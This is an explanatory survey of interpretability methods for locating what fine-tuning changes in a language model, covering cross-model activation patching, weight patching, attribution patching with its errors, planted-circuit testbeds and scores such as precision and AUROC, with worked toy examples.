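# Testing claims about what fine-tuning changes in a model, using planted circuits and planted changes

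## Why claims about fine-tuning need a known answer

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained neural network on a smaller dataset. Developers use it to turn a language model that only continues text into one that answers questions, follows instructions or declines dangerous requests. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) note in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* that the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is often ten to a thousand times lower in fine-tuning than in the original training. The network is called the base model before fine-tuning and the fine-tuned model afterward. The two have the same architecture and differ only in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

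Subtracting a model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterwards shows which weights changed and by how much. For a modern model, the result is billions of mostly tiny numbers, which alone give little hint of which changes produce the new behaviour. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computations a network performs internally, have methods for identifying those changes. The methods often disagree, and on an ordinary model nobody knows the right answer. Several groups have therefore built models in which they fix part of the answer in advance.

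### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, the residual stream. Its layers act on that vector in turn. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Both read from the residual stream and add their output back to it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, write the update that layer $l$ makes to a token's vector $h^l$ as

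$$h^{l+1} = h^l + \text{Attn}^l(h^l) + \text{MLP}^l\big(h^l + \text{Attn}^l(h^l)\big),$$

leaving out a normalisation step. An MLP consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, and adds its own output vector, multiplied by that number, to the stream. Since components only ever add to the stream, a head in layer 20 can pick up something that a neuron wrote in layer 2.

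Fine-tuning can adjust every weight or only some. A common way to train fewer numbers is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA. *Adapters as Data* (2026) describes this method as freezing the pretrained model and learning a low-rank update for selected weight matrices. The model uses $W + BA$ in place of a matrix $W$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank is 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The experimenter decides where the weights can change by choosing which matrices receive an adapter.

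Researchers describe how a network's components work together by treating the network as a graph. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for this kind of analysis, defines the nodes as attention heads, MLP layers or single neurons, and an edge as a path by which one component's output feeds into another. A circuit is the subset of nodes and edges that carries out a given task. The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

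Researchers find circuits by interfering with the network. Ablation replaces a component's activation to see what depends on it. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three replacements: zero, an average over many prompts, or the value from another prompt. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another and measures how much the output changes. Attribution patching estimates the same effect from gradients, which takes much less computation when a model has many thousands of edges.

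### A few neurons, one circuit or the whole network

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and it can make a model less toxic. Lee and colleagues proposed in 2024 that it does so by turning down a few neurons that write toxic content into the residual stream. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* They picked the 256 neurons whose output vectors were most closely aligned with a "toxic" direction, set those neurons' activations in the base model to their average values after DPO, and measured the toxicity of the resulting text. The patch reproduced only 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, and about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. DPO had shifted activations slightly across all the MLP neurons, so that a little over half now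 pushed away from toxicity and the rest pushed towards it. When Yang and colleagues patched the neurons that pushed away, two of the models became less toxic than DPO had made them and the other two came close.

Chen and colleagues used similar tools and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They ranked neurons by how much their activations changed during safety training with DPO, then patched the top-ranked neurons into a model without that training. About 20,000 neurons, between 2.9% and 5.7% of the total in three models, recovered over 90% of the safety performance, while random sets of the same size had no effect. That is a small share of the network but nearly eighty times the 256 neurons above, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as "a few". The training method also matters. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned by learning factors that rescale activations, and they applied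 these only to the MLP layers. The change had to start in those layers because the attention weights could not be trained.

Other studies try to trace the effect of fine-tuning to a particular layer. In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) copied hidden states from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B into the base version, one layer at a time, and found the effect concentrated in the middle layers. A sparse regression then gave a nonzero coefficient only to layer 8 of 16. This is thin evidence for a general claim, since it comes from one pair of small models and 80 preference pairs. The coefficient is also negative, which is odd for a layer that is supposed to produce the gain.

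Other studies describe the change in terms of circuits. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) followed the IOI circuit through fine-tuning on the same task and found that training strengthened the existing mechanism rather than adding a new one. Some backup heads, for instance, took over the job of the heads that copy the right name to the output. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) object that GPT-2 already solves IOI about 98% of the time, so fine-tuning had little to add. They chose arithmetic tasks on which the base models did badly. On these tasks, the circuits kept most of their nodes, but the edges changed two to three times as much as the nodes did. The objection is fair, though some of that gap may come from how the changes were counted. If a node stays in the circuit as long as any one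 of its edges does, nodes will look more stable than edges almost regardless of what training did.

In Jain and colleagues' version, fine-tuning mostly puts a thin "wrapper" over abilities that survive underneath. The general claim behind much of this work is that fine-tuning mainly repurposes what the base model could already do. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, judged that this claim still lacked conclusive evidence.

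### Edited sites and causal sites

Two methods can locate the same behaviour in different parts of the same pair of models. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B on an instruction to answer in capital letters. Activation patching, which copied activations from the tuned model into the base model, identified attention heads in the middle layers and neurons near them. Weight patching, which copied the weights of one component at a time, identified neurons in the early layers, with little overlap between the two sets of components.

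Sun and colleagues do not see this as a contradiction, because they think the early neurons create the signal that means "use capitals" and the middle heads collect it and pass it on. This would fit the finding that ablating a few of those heads badly damaged the behaviour, while restoring them alone brought back little of it. The account may well be right, but nobody planted the capital-letters behaviour in known neurons, so the experiment cannot rule out that one of the methods is wrong about some of the places it identified.

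They distinguish edited sites, which are sets of weights that fine-tuning altered, from causal sites, which are places where replacing activations switches the new behaviour on or off. Suppose that fine-tuning alters one neuron in layer 2, which now writes a new signal, and that an untouched head in layer 12 carries the signal to the end of the prompt. Replacing the head's output with its value from the base model removes the behaviour, so the head is a causal site even though its weights are identical in both models. An edited site may also not be causal, since training slightly changes many weights that make no difference to the behaviour.

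In real models, the location of a change can differ from the location that affects behaviour. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compared two versions of a 64-layer coding model and found weight changes distributed across the network, but swapping only the middle 32 layers reproduced the full difference in behaviour. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, studied activations across four models and six datasets. They found that the layers whose attention patterns changed most were often not the layers that attribution patching rated most important. A large change in activations therefore doesn't by itself establish where the weights changed or which layers cause the difference in behaviour. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) calls such a finding correlational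 because it identifies only a candidate location, which still needs a causal test.

Knowing which part of a model causes a behaviour is also not enough to decide where to train. *Behemoth* (2026) used models trained on invented facts and found that activation patching identified the first block of the network. That block was the best place to edit with ROME, a technique for rewriting individual facts, but fine-tuning did less collateral damage in the last blocks. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) reports that confining training to components chosen beforehand by a localisation method made the circuit shift more than unrestricted training did.

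### Checking a method without an answer key

Researchers usually defend a circuit with a faithfulness score: ablate everything outside the circuit and see how closely the remainder reproduces the full model's output. Geng and colleagues tested whether that score picks the better of two circuits of equal size, where "better" meant agreeing more often with the full model's answers on new prompts. Among circuits from four discovery methods on four language-model tasks, the score preferred the worse one in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method. The type of ablation mattered a great deal. For a task about completing a range of years, the researchers also generated circuits by swapping some components of a published circuit for components outside it. Among pairs of these, the error rate was 4.4% with activations from other prompts and 53.4% with zeros. (Their test of which circuit is better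 also uses ablation, so it is not a final judge either.)

Comparing two models involves further choices that can affect the result. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) extracted circuits from models trained to predict steps in short logical proofs. Two models seemed to share most of their important attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties between equally scored heads, but the overlap fell sharply with random tie-breaking.

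Model diffing, which compares the internals or outputs of two related models, has had similar problems. Minder and colleagues examined the crosscoder, a tool that learns one dictionary of features for both models and flags those that only one model uses. The standard version flagged 3,176 features as exclusive to a chat model. Most of these failed a closer check, because the training objective could erase a feature from the base model's side of the dictionary even when the base model had it.

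When the true circuit is unknown, some work uses an estimated one instead. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) treats the circuit that attribution patching finds in a fully fine-tuned Mistral-7B as ground truth, and justifies this by the model's 100% accuracy on the tasks. That accuracy shows that the model solves the tasks, but not whether attribution patching has correctly identified how. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that validating a procedure for checking circuits requires testing whether it can tell true circuits from false ones, and that nobody knows the true circuits in the models people care about. They therefore built models whose circuits they knew.

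### Four kinds of testbed

Testbeds differ in which part of the answer the builders control. In some, the builders know the circuit before fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues used Tracr, which compiles a short program into transformer weights, to make a model that counts one letter in a string, and then fine-tuned it to count another. In others, the builders know which weights could change. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, trained language models on examples with deliberately wrong labels and changed only two chosen layers during that training, so the models had to memorise the errors there.

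When a model has a known mechanism, its builders know the computation it performs after training. For example, Gupta and colleagues trained 86 small transformers so that selected components carry out selected steps of a known procedure. When only the behaviour is known, the builders know the training data and what the model does after training, but not the computation it performs. These models are often model organisms, which researchers deliberately train to have an unusual property. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) and *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) both test diffing methods on such models.

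| Testbed | What it lets one verify | What it leaves unknown | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known start | Whether a method finds the original circuit, and whether that circuit survives | The circuit after fine-tuning | Jain and colleagues |
| Known place | Whether a method points to the weights that were free to change | What those weights compute, and which of them matter | Dankers and Titov |
| Known mechanism | Whether a method recovers the right components or steps | Which weight changes produced the mechanism | Gupta and colleagues |
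| Known behaviour | Whether a method reveals the planted behaviour | Where in the network it sits, and how it works | *Delta-Crosscoder* |

Planting a behaviour is the easiest of these to do in a large language model, but it gives the weakest answer key. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found another drawback: how easily interpretability methods can read such a model depends strongly on how it was trained, even after controlling for how strongly it shows the behaviour.

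Most testbeds are built to check a circuit in a single model. A typical example is InterpBench, by Gupta and colleagues. Each of its transformers contains a known circuit, but none comes with a base model that lacked it, so they cannot by themselves test a claim about what fine-tuning changed. Fewer testbeds plant a change between two models, and many of those plant only a behaviour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) instead uses TinyChange, a benchmark that alters five language models by graded amounts of fine-tuning, pruning or random noise, giving 290 variants. TinyChange tests whether a method detects that a model has changed, but not whether it locates the change.

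Diffing methods have only recently had a shared benchmark. In February 2026, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues wrote in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that nobody had systematically compared the two main families of methods for listing behavioural differences, and that the field had no established criteria for doing so. By August, *Diff Mining* (2026) had evaluated a new method on an existing diffing benchmark. A literature search in December 2026 found no published benchmark that scores patching and diffing methods together on planted fine-tuning changes. Scores for patching come mostly from circuits in single models and scores for diffing mostly from planted behaviours, so the two cannot be compared directly.

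## Patching activations between a model and its fine-tuned version

Activation patching usually involves one model and two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model should continue with "Rome". The experimenter picks a second prompt that differs only in what is being studied, such as "The Louvre is in", runs the model on it and saves the activations. The experimenter then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one component's activation with the saved value, and lets the later components recompute. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. Repeating this for every component shows where the information flows.

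The choice of the second prompt limits what the experiment can find. If the second prompt were the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" instead of the Louvre prompt, patching would identify the components that track the language of the text and miss those that track the landmark.

### One prompt, two models

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, introduced a version with one prompt and two models, which they call cross-model activation patching. The experimenter runs the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same input, copies one activation from the fine-tuned run into the base run, and measures how much of the difference in output comes back. If $M$ is a number read off the output, such as the probability of the correct answer, then

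$$\text{share restored} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{base}}}{M_{\text{tuned}} - M_{\text{base}}}.$$

A share of 0 means the copied activation made no difference, and a share of 1 means it reproduced the whole effect of fine-tuning. Both runs use the same input, so any difference between them comes from the weights.

The method assumes that a vector from one model means the same thing in the other. This is plausible, since fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, but not guaranteed. Prakash and colleagues remark that their fine-tuned models could have encoded information in completely different directions, but happened not to. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) lists the related dangers that the copied state may be unlike anything the receiving model normally processes, or may open a normally dormant pathway.

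In this section, insertion means copying a fine-tuned activation into the base model, which tests whether that activation is enough to produce the new behaviour. Removal means copying a base activation into the fine-tuned model, which tests whether the new behaviour depends on the activation that was replaced. (Within a single model, the corresponding terms are denoising and noising.) Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two operations are not symmetric and that neither result implies the other. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the same point about published claims: a successful insertion identifies one sufficient way to control a behaviour, but researchers often describe it as *the* mechanism.

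The two directions sometimes agree. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared two checkpoints of OLMo 2 on a score that was −0.12 before fine-tuning and −0.50 after it. Swapping the states at the positions of the text changed the score little at any layer, in either direction. Swapping the states at the positions after the text, at layer 14, moved the base model's score to −0.59 and the fine-tuned model's to −0.02. These shifts are about 124% and 126% of the gap between the two checkpoints. Since such a share can exceed 100%, it is better read as a measure of influence than as a part of a fixed total.

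It also matters whether a recovery percentage is measured against the fine-tuned model's total performance or only its gain over the base model. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), copying the activations at layer 18 along just 16 directions recovered 91–94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. The share of the gain must be lower, because the base model already scored 36.3% and even a patch that did nothing would have recovered a good part of the total. The same experiments include a more informative comparison, in which copying a set of coordinates with a known geometric meaning raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%.

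### Entity tracking before and after fine-tuning

Prakash and colleagues wanted to know why training a model on arithmetic makes it better at tracking objects. Their prompts describe seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q...") and then ask what one of them contains. Llama-7B answers correctly 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Vicuna-7B, the same model fine-tuned on user conversations, reaches 67%. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, both versions of Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic, reach 82%. Goat-7B was trained with a low-rank adapter, and FLoat-7B was trained on the same data without one.

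In the base model, the researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads in four groups. One group gathers information at an earlier mention of the box label. A second finds the position of the right object in the list, and a third passes that position to the end of the prompt. The last group, the "value fetchers", uses the position to attend to the object and copy its name into the answer. When they replaced all other heads with their average activations, the circuit kept 100% of Llama's accuracy, 97% of Vicuna's, 89% of Goat's and 88% of FLoat's. Random circuits of the same size scored almost zero. The groups also seemed to do the same jobs in all four models.

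Copying the value fetchers' outputs from either arithmetic model into Llama raised Llama's accuracy to that model's level. Copying the heads that transmit the position also helped substantially. Prakash and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning enhances an existing mechanism rather than replacing it.

There is good evidence that the old circuit survives, but the evidence that it accounts for the improvement is weaker than it looks from the 88% and 89%, which are again shares of total accuracy. On its own, the original circuit scores 73% inside Goat and 72% inside FLoat. Those scores are 7 and 6 points above the base model, out of a gain of 16, so more than half of the gain depends on heads outside the circuit. A fresh search in the two arithmetic models found circuits of 175 heads, which roughly contained the original 72. Prakash and colleagues count the added heads as enhancement because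 they do the same jobs as the old ones, but someone who defines a circuit by its components could fairly say that it more than doubled in size.

The analysis also could not separate changes in the heads from changes in the MLPs, because it left every MLP layer in place. The cross-model patches went only from the fine-tuned models into Llama. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that the study covers only one task and three fine-tuned models.

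The patching result is the easiest to misread. The value fetchers are the last step of the circuit, so their output reflects whatever happened before them. Copying that output restores everything, but this doesn't show that training improved the value fetchers themselves.

### Why a perfect patch can miss the edit

For example, a simple network might have two components, A and B. Component A computes $a = w \cdot x$, component B computes $b = 3a$, and the output is $b$. In the base model $w = 1$, so for the input $x = 1$, $a = 1$ and the output is 3. Fine-tuning changes $w$ to 2 but does not change B, so for the same input $a = 2$ and the output is 6.

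| Change made to the base model | Output | Share restored |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0% |
| Copy the activation $a$ from the fine-tuned model | 6 | 100% |
| Copy the activation $b$ from the fine-tuned model | 6 | 100% |
| Swap in A's fine-tuned weight | 6 | 100% |
| Swap in B's fine-tuned weight | 3 | 0% |

Activation patching scores A and B equally because both are causal sites, but fine-tuning edited only A. Patching in the other direction doesn't help, since putting either base activation back into the fine-tuned model returns the output to 3. Ranking components by how much their activations changed is worse, because the difference is 1 at $a$ and 3 at $b$, so B ranks first. Only swapping the weights identifies A as the edited component.

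The value fetchers could be like B, with all the improvement coming from upstream components, or fine-tuning could have changed the value fetchers themselves. Their patching score would be the same in either case.

Patching a whole layer, as Chaudhury did, makes the same problem worse. If the patch replaces the complete residual stream at every position, the result is the same as running the fine-tuned model up to that layer and the base model from there on. A high score at layer 8 then includes everything that layers 1 to 7 contributed, so it can't be attributed to layer 8 alone.

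In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) object to activation patching mainly because this overwriting prevents it from distinguishing a component that extracts new information from one that passes it along. They swap weights instead, and can limit the swap to chosen components and token positions, so that the fine-tuned weights process one word of the prompt and the base weights process the rest. The weight patching of Sun and colleagues applies each swap to the whole prompt.

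Sun and colleagues use the formula for the share restored given above, but open-ended text offers no single correct token to score, so their $M$ is the similarity between an internal activation and a direction that represents the instruction. A high score therefore means that the swapped weights restored the internal signal, but not necessarily the behaviour. For an attention head, they swap only the query and output matrices, because several heads may share the key and value matrices. If fine-tuning had changed only the keys or values, this head-level swap would not detect the change.

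Weight swaps also become harder to interpret when training edits more than one component. Suppose fine-tuning moves $w$ from 1 to 2 and B's multiplier from 3 to 4, so the output rises from 3 to 8. Swapping A's weight alone raises the output to 6, which is 60% of the change, and swapping B's alone raises it to 4, which is 20%. The remaining 20% appears only when both edits are in place, so it can't be attributed to either one alone.

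*Same Targets, Different Computation* measures this kind of dependence by swapping a model's late layers for their fine-tuned versions in two settings, once with the base model's earlier states and once with the fine-tuned model's, and comparing the effects. In the toy network, swapping B adds 1 in the first setting (from 3 to 4) and 2 in the second (from 6 to 8). The difference of 1 is the missing 20% of the total change from 3 to 8.

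### Estimating the effect from a gradient

Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for every component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, note that a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Attribution patching replaces all these runs with one calculation. For an insertion into the base model, the estimate is

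$$\text{estimated effect} = (a_{\text{tuned}} - a_{\text{base}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\right|_{\text{base}}.$$

Attribution patching multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with that activation. Computing this product for every component takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total.

In the network of A and B, the estimate is exact. The difference times the gradient is 1 × 3 at $a$ and 3 × 1 at $b$. Both products equal the true effect of 3, so attribution patching, like exact patching, cannot be used to locate the edit. Attribution patching also introduces its own errors whenever the output responds nonlinearly.

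Suppose the output is $\text{ReLU}(a - 1.5)$, where ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, and fine-tuning moves $a$ from 1 to 2. The output rises from 0 to 0.5, so the true effect is 0.5. At $a = 1$, the gradient is 0 because $a$ is below the threshold, so attribution patching predicts no effect. At $a = 2$, the gradient is 1, so it predicts an effect of 1, twice the true effect.

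Integrated gradients repair this by averaging the gradient along the way. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) defined the method, originally for measuring how much each input feature matters, as an integral along the straight line between two points:

$$(a_{\text{tuned}} - a_{\text{base}}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\big(a_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(a_{\text{tuned}} - a_{\text{base}})\big)\, d\alpha.$$

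In practice, one averages the gradient over a few points. If we split the range from 1 to 2 into ten equal intervals, their midpoints are 1.05, 1.15 and so on up to 1.95. The gradient is 0 at the five midpoints below 1.5 and 1 at the five above it, so the average is 0.5, which is correct.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, brought this idea to circuit discovery and found that five steps were enough in their experiments. They evaluate the gradient at the end of each step, which in the ReLU example would give 0.6. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses midpoints at no extra cost, and notes that the error then shrinks with the square of the number of steps instead of in proportion to it. (That rate assumes a smooth gradient, which a ReLU does not have.)

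Hanna and colleagues' method must be changed to compare two models. It blends the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens, of two different prompts. If both models read the same prompt and fine-tuning has not changed the embeddings, the two sets of embeddings are identical, so the path has to run between the two models' activations or weights instead. Hanna and colleagues mention an existing method that blends activations within one model, and report that it is slower because the computation it needs grows with the number of layers.

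A zero gradient can also come from the choice of $M$. Researchers often measure a patch's effect by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the patched and unpatched outputs, which measures how far one probability distribution is from the other. Before any patch, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient with respect to every activation is also zero. As *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) points out, attribution patching then fails completely. Anyone who used it to compare two models, starting from the base model and measuring the divergence from that model's own output, would conclude that fine-tuning changed nothing.

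### False negatives and how to reduce them

Kramár and colleagues worry more about components that attribution patching misses than about those it overrates. Properly patching the top-ranked components takes little compute and reveals which ones are overrated. Finding a missed component would mean testing every component, which the method is supposed to avoid. They identify two common causes of these false negatives.

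One is saturation, as in the ReLU example. It is common in attention, where a head may already give nearly all its weight to one token, so a small change in its query or key has almost no effect even though a large change would redirect it. They address this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only from that point on. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

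The other problem is cancellation. A component may affect the output directly and also indirectly, through later components that have the opposite effect. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a true total of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 11%, the estimate becomes 10 − 9.99 = 0.01, and an important component drops far down the ranking. To counter this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the calculation once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values. The two remedies together are called AtP\*.

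In the AtP\* paper's tests on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching found the important components with less compute than the other fast methods, and AtP\* missed fewer of them. AtP\* could still miss some, so the paper adds a check that patches random subsets of the components the ranking left out and uses the results to bound how large a missed effect could be.

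*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error to the network outside the patched component. If $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$, the error is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top} H \delta$. The curvature in this term was 2 to 66 times larger than that of the patched neuron's own activation function and almost uncorrelated with it. Corrections based on the neuron alone gave errors above 750%, which is worse than no correction. Adding the full term takes about three times as much compute as one backward pass, and a five-step version cut the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.

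Zhang and Wang also divide this term by the first-order estimate to get a reliability score, so that the extra computation can be limited to doubtful components. The score fails at sharp thresholds. In the ReLU example, the gradient at $a = 2$ is 1 and the second derivative is 0, so the score indicates a perfectly reliable estimate, even though the estimate is double the true effect. Their derivation assumes smooth functions, and the activation functions in most current language models are smooth, but a smooth function with a steep bend can behave much like one with a sharp threshold. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) instead patches a few components exactly and uses the results to learn how to correct the estimates for the rest.

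Kramár and colleagues tested pairs of prompts in a single model, as did Zhang and Wang. The quadratic term gives some reason to expect better results between a model and its fine-tuned version, because fine-tuning often changes individual activations only slightly, and halving the change in an activation halves the estimated effect but quarters the leading error. Their experiments do not settle whether this holds in practice.

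Sun and colleagues test weight changes directly by multiplying the change in each weight by the gradient with respect to that weight. In the toy network this finds the edit, because A's weight changed by 1 with a gradient of 3 and B's did not change. In Llama-2-13B, testing every neuron exactly took about 20 days on three graphics cards, while their estimate took 28 seconds. The estimate was less accurate. Its top 1,000 neurons overlapped with those from the exact test by 80% in the 3-billion-parameter model, 53% in the 8-billion one and 49% in the 13-billion one. The overlap for the top 20 heads stayed near two thirds at all three sizes.

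### Duplicate and cooperating components

All these estimates approximate the effect of patching one component at a time, which can mislead even when it is measured exactly. Suppose experimenters plant the same new feature in two neurons, and either one is enough to produce the behaviour. Removing one from the fine-tuned model changes nothing, because the other still produces the behaviour, but inserting one into the base model produces the whole behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this as an OR gate. In an AND gate, where the behaviour needs both components, the results are reversed.

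| How the two components combine | Insert one into the base model | Remove one from the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (OR) | 100% of the behaviour appears | 0% disappears |
| Both are needed (AND) | 0% appears | 100% disappears |
| Their effects add equally | 50% appears | 50% disappears |
| One feeds the other, as A feeds B | 100% appears | 100% disappears |

A researcher who used only removal would score both duplicates at zero and conclude that neither mattered, although both are correct answers. Comparing the two columns distinguishes the cases, but locating the edit within a chain still requires a weight swap.

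Real models contain partial versions of these gates, such as the backup heads in indirect object identification, which take over when researchers ablate the main ones. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect, so removal showed only the remaining 30%. AtP\* has the same limitation because Kramár and colleagues take the removal effect as the truth to be estimated. They acknowledge that components hidden by compensation could count as further false negatives that their scores leave out.

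Something similar happens with newly learned facts. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned four models on invented facts about which actors starred together, then swapped in the fine-tuned weights at selected words. Swapping them in at only the first actor's name and the last word of the prompt nearly reproduced the fully fine-tuned model. In some models and sentences, either place alone was enough to perform well. With fine-tuned weights everywhere except these two places, accuracy was close to zero. This last test is the useful one for checking redundancy, because it removes both places at once and shows that there is no third route.

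In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) systematically patched the key-value cache in both directions, using three models of up to 8 billion parameters and 12 fine-tuning tasks. This cache stores what a model's attention heads will later read from earlier tokens. Patching it separates how a fine-tuned model processed the earlier tokens from how its weights generate the next one.

For habits such as answering in German or refusing harmless requests, the fine-tuned model's cache was enough to make the base model behave the same way, and the fine-tuned model mostly lost the habit when it ran on the base model's cache. Skills such as extracting data into a fixed format mostly depended on the weights that generate the answer. Mixed cases were rarer. Step-by-step reasoning in Llama looked like an OR gate because either the cache or the weights sufficed, although the base model already did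 some of this before fine-tuning. Harmful answers learned from narrow training looked like an AND gate in the Qwen models, requiring both the cache and the weights, when the patch left out the last token of the prompt.

Two of their results show that removal tests can mislead. On one task, giving the fine-tuned model the base model's cache throughout made 17–41% of its completions collapse into repetition, so the behaviour disappeared partly because the patch damaged the model. Habits also moved towards the OR pattern with higher learning rates or with full fine-tuning instead of adapters. A removal test would then show a smaller effect, even though the cache still carried the behaviour.

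*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examines how these gates affect automatic circuit discovery, which mostly relies on removal. A method that removes connections one after another finds only one side of an OR gate. Removing the first duplicate has no effect, so the method discards it and then has to keep the second. The order of the search determines which one it keeps. Gradient methods find neither side. If 0 and 1 stand for the base and fine-tuned values of two components, an OR gate is $A_1 + A_2 - A_1A_2$. Its gradient with respect to $A_1$ is $1 - A_2$, which is 1 in the base model and 0 in the fine-tuned one. For an AND gate, $A_1A_2$, the gradient is 0 in the base model and 1 in the fine-tuned one.

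Integrated gradients detect every component but do not show how the components combine. If two components move together from 0 to 1, the average gradient for each is 0.5 whether they form an OR gate, form an AND gate, or have effects that simply add. The two plain gradients, one taken in each model, are more informative about how the components combine than their average is.

Testing every pair of components would also reveal the gates, but 1,000 heads make almost 500,000 pairs, and there are too many larger groups to test. Chen, Zhu and colleagues instead run each discovery method in both directions, removal and insertion, and compare the resulting circuits. Connections that only removal finds belong to AND gates, those that only insertion finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find have additive effects. The two circuits need to be about the same size, because otherwise additive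 connections that fall just below the smaller circuit's cutoff are misclassified. In GPT-2 small, the OR gates found this way almost always joined components with the same function, while the AND gates typically joined components with different functions.

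## Scoring a method against the known answer

Attribution patching and similar methods give every component a score, and a researcher keeps the components that score above some cutoff. The builders of a testbed know which components are correct, so they can count how many correct and incorrect ones the method kept.

### What the scores count

Suppose 5 of a model's 100 edges are true, meaning they belong to the planted circuit. A method returns 15 edges: all 5 true ones and 10 false ones.

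| Score | Definition | In the example | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of the true edges that the method returned | 5/5 = 100% | Share of all edges returned (15%) |
| Precision | Share of the returned edges that are true | 5/15 = 33% | Share of all edges that are true (5%) |
| False positive rate | Share of the false edges that the method returned | 10/95 = 10.5% | Share of all edges returned (15%) |

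Two thirds of the edges on this list are wrong, yet its recall is perfect and its false positive rate looks small. That rate is the 10 mistakes divided by all 95 false edges, and most edges in a network are false. In a graph of 30,000 edges with 50 true ones, the same rate would put about 3,150 false edges on the list, and precision would be below 2%.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve avoids choosing a cutoff. It plots recall against the false positive rate as the cutoff moves down the ranking. The area under it, AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen true edge scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half:

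$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{true}} > s_{\text{false}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{true}} = s_{\text{false}}).$$

A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and a random one averages 0.5. Suppose the 10 false edges in the example take the top ten places and the 5 true ones come next. Each true edge still outranks 85 of the 95 false ones, so AUROC is 85/95, or 0.89, even though none of the top ten edges is true. A random ranking can also score well above 0.5 by chance when there are so few true edges. With 5 among 100, about one random ranking in twenty scores above 0.72.

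Other scores fix the length of the list. Recall at k% is the share of the true components that appear in the top k% of the ranking, and its chance level is k%. Its maximum can be low. In the example, the top 1% of the 100 edges is one edge, so recall at 1% cannot exceed 20%. Accuracy at k is the share of the top k components that are true, and its chance level is the share of true components overall. If experimenters confine fine-tuning to 2 of 12 layers, two random guesses score 17% on average. If they count a success when at least one guess is right, chance rises to 32%.

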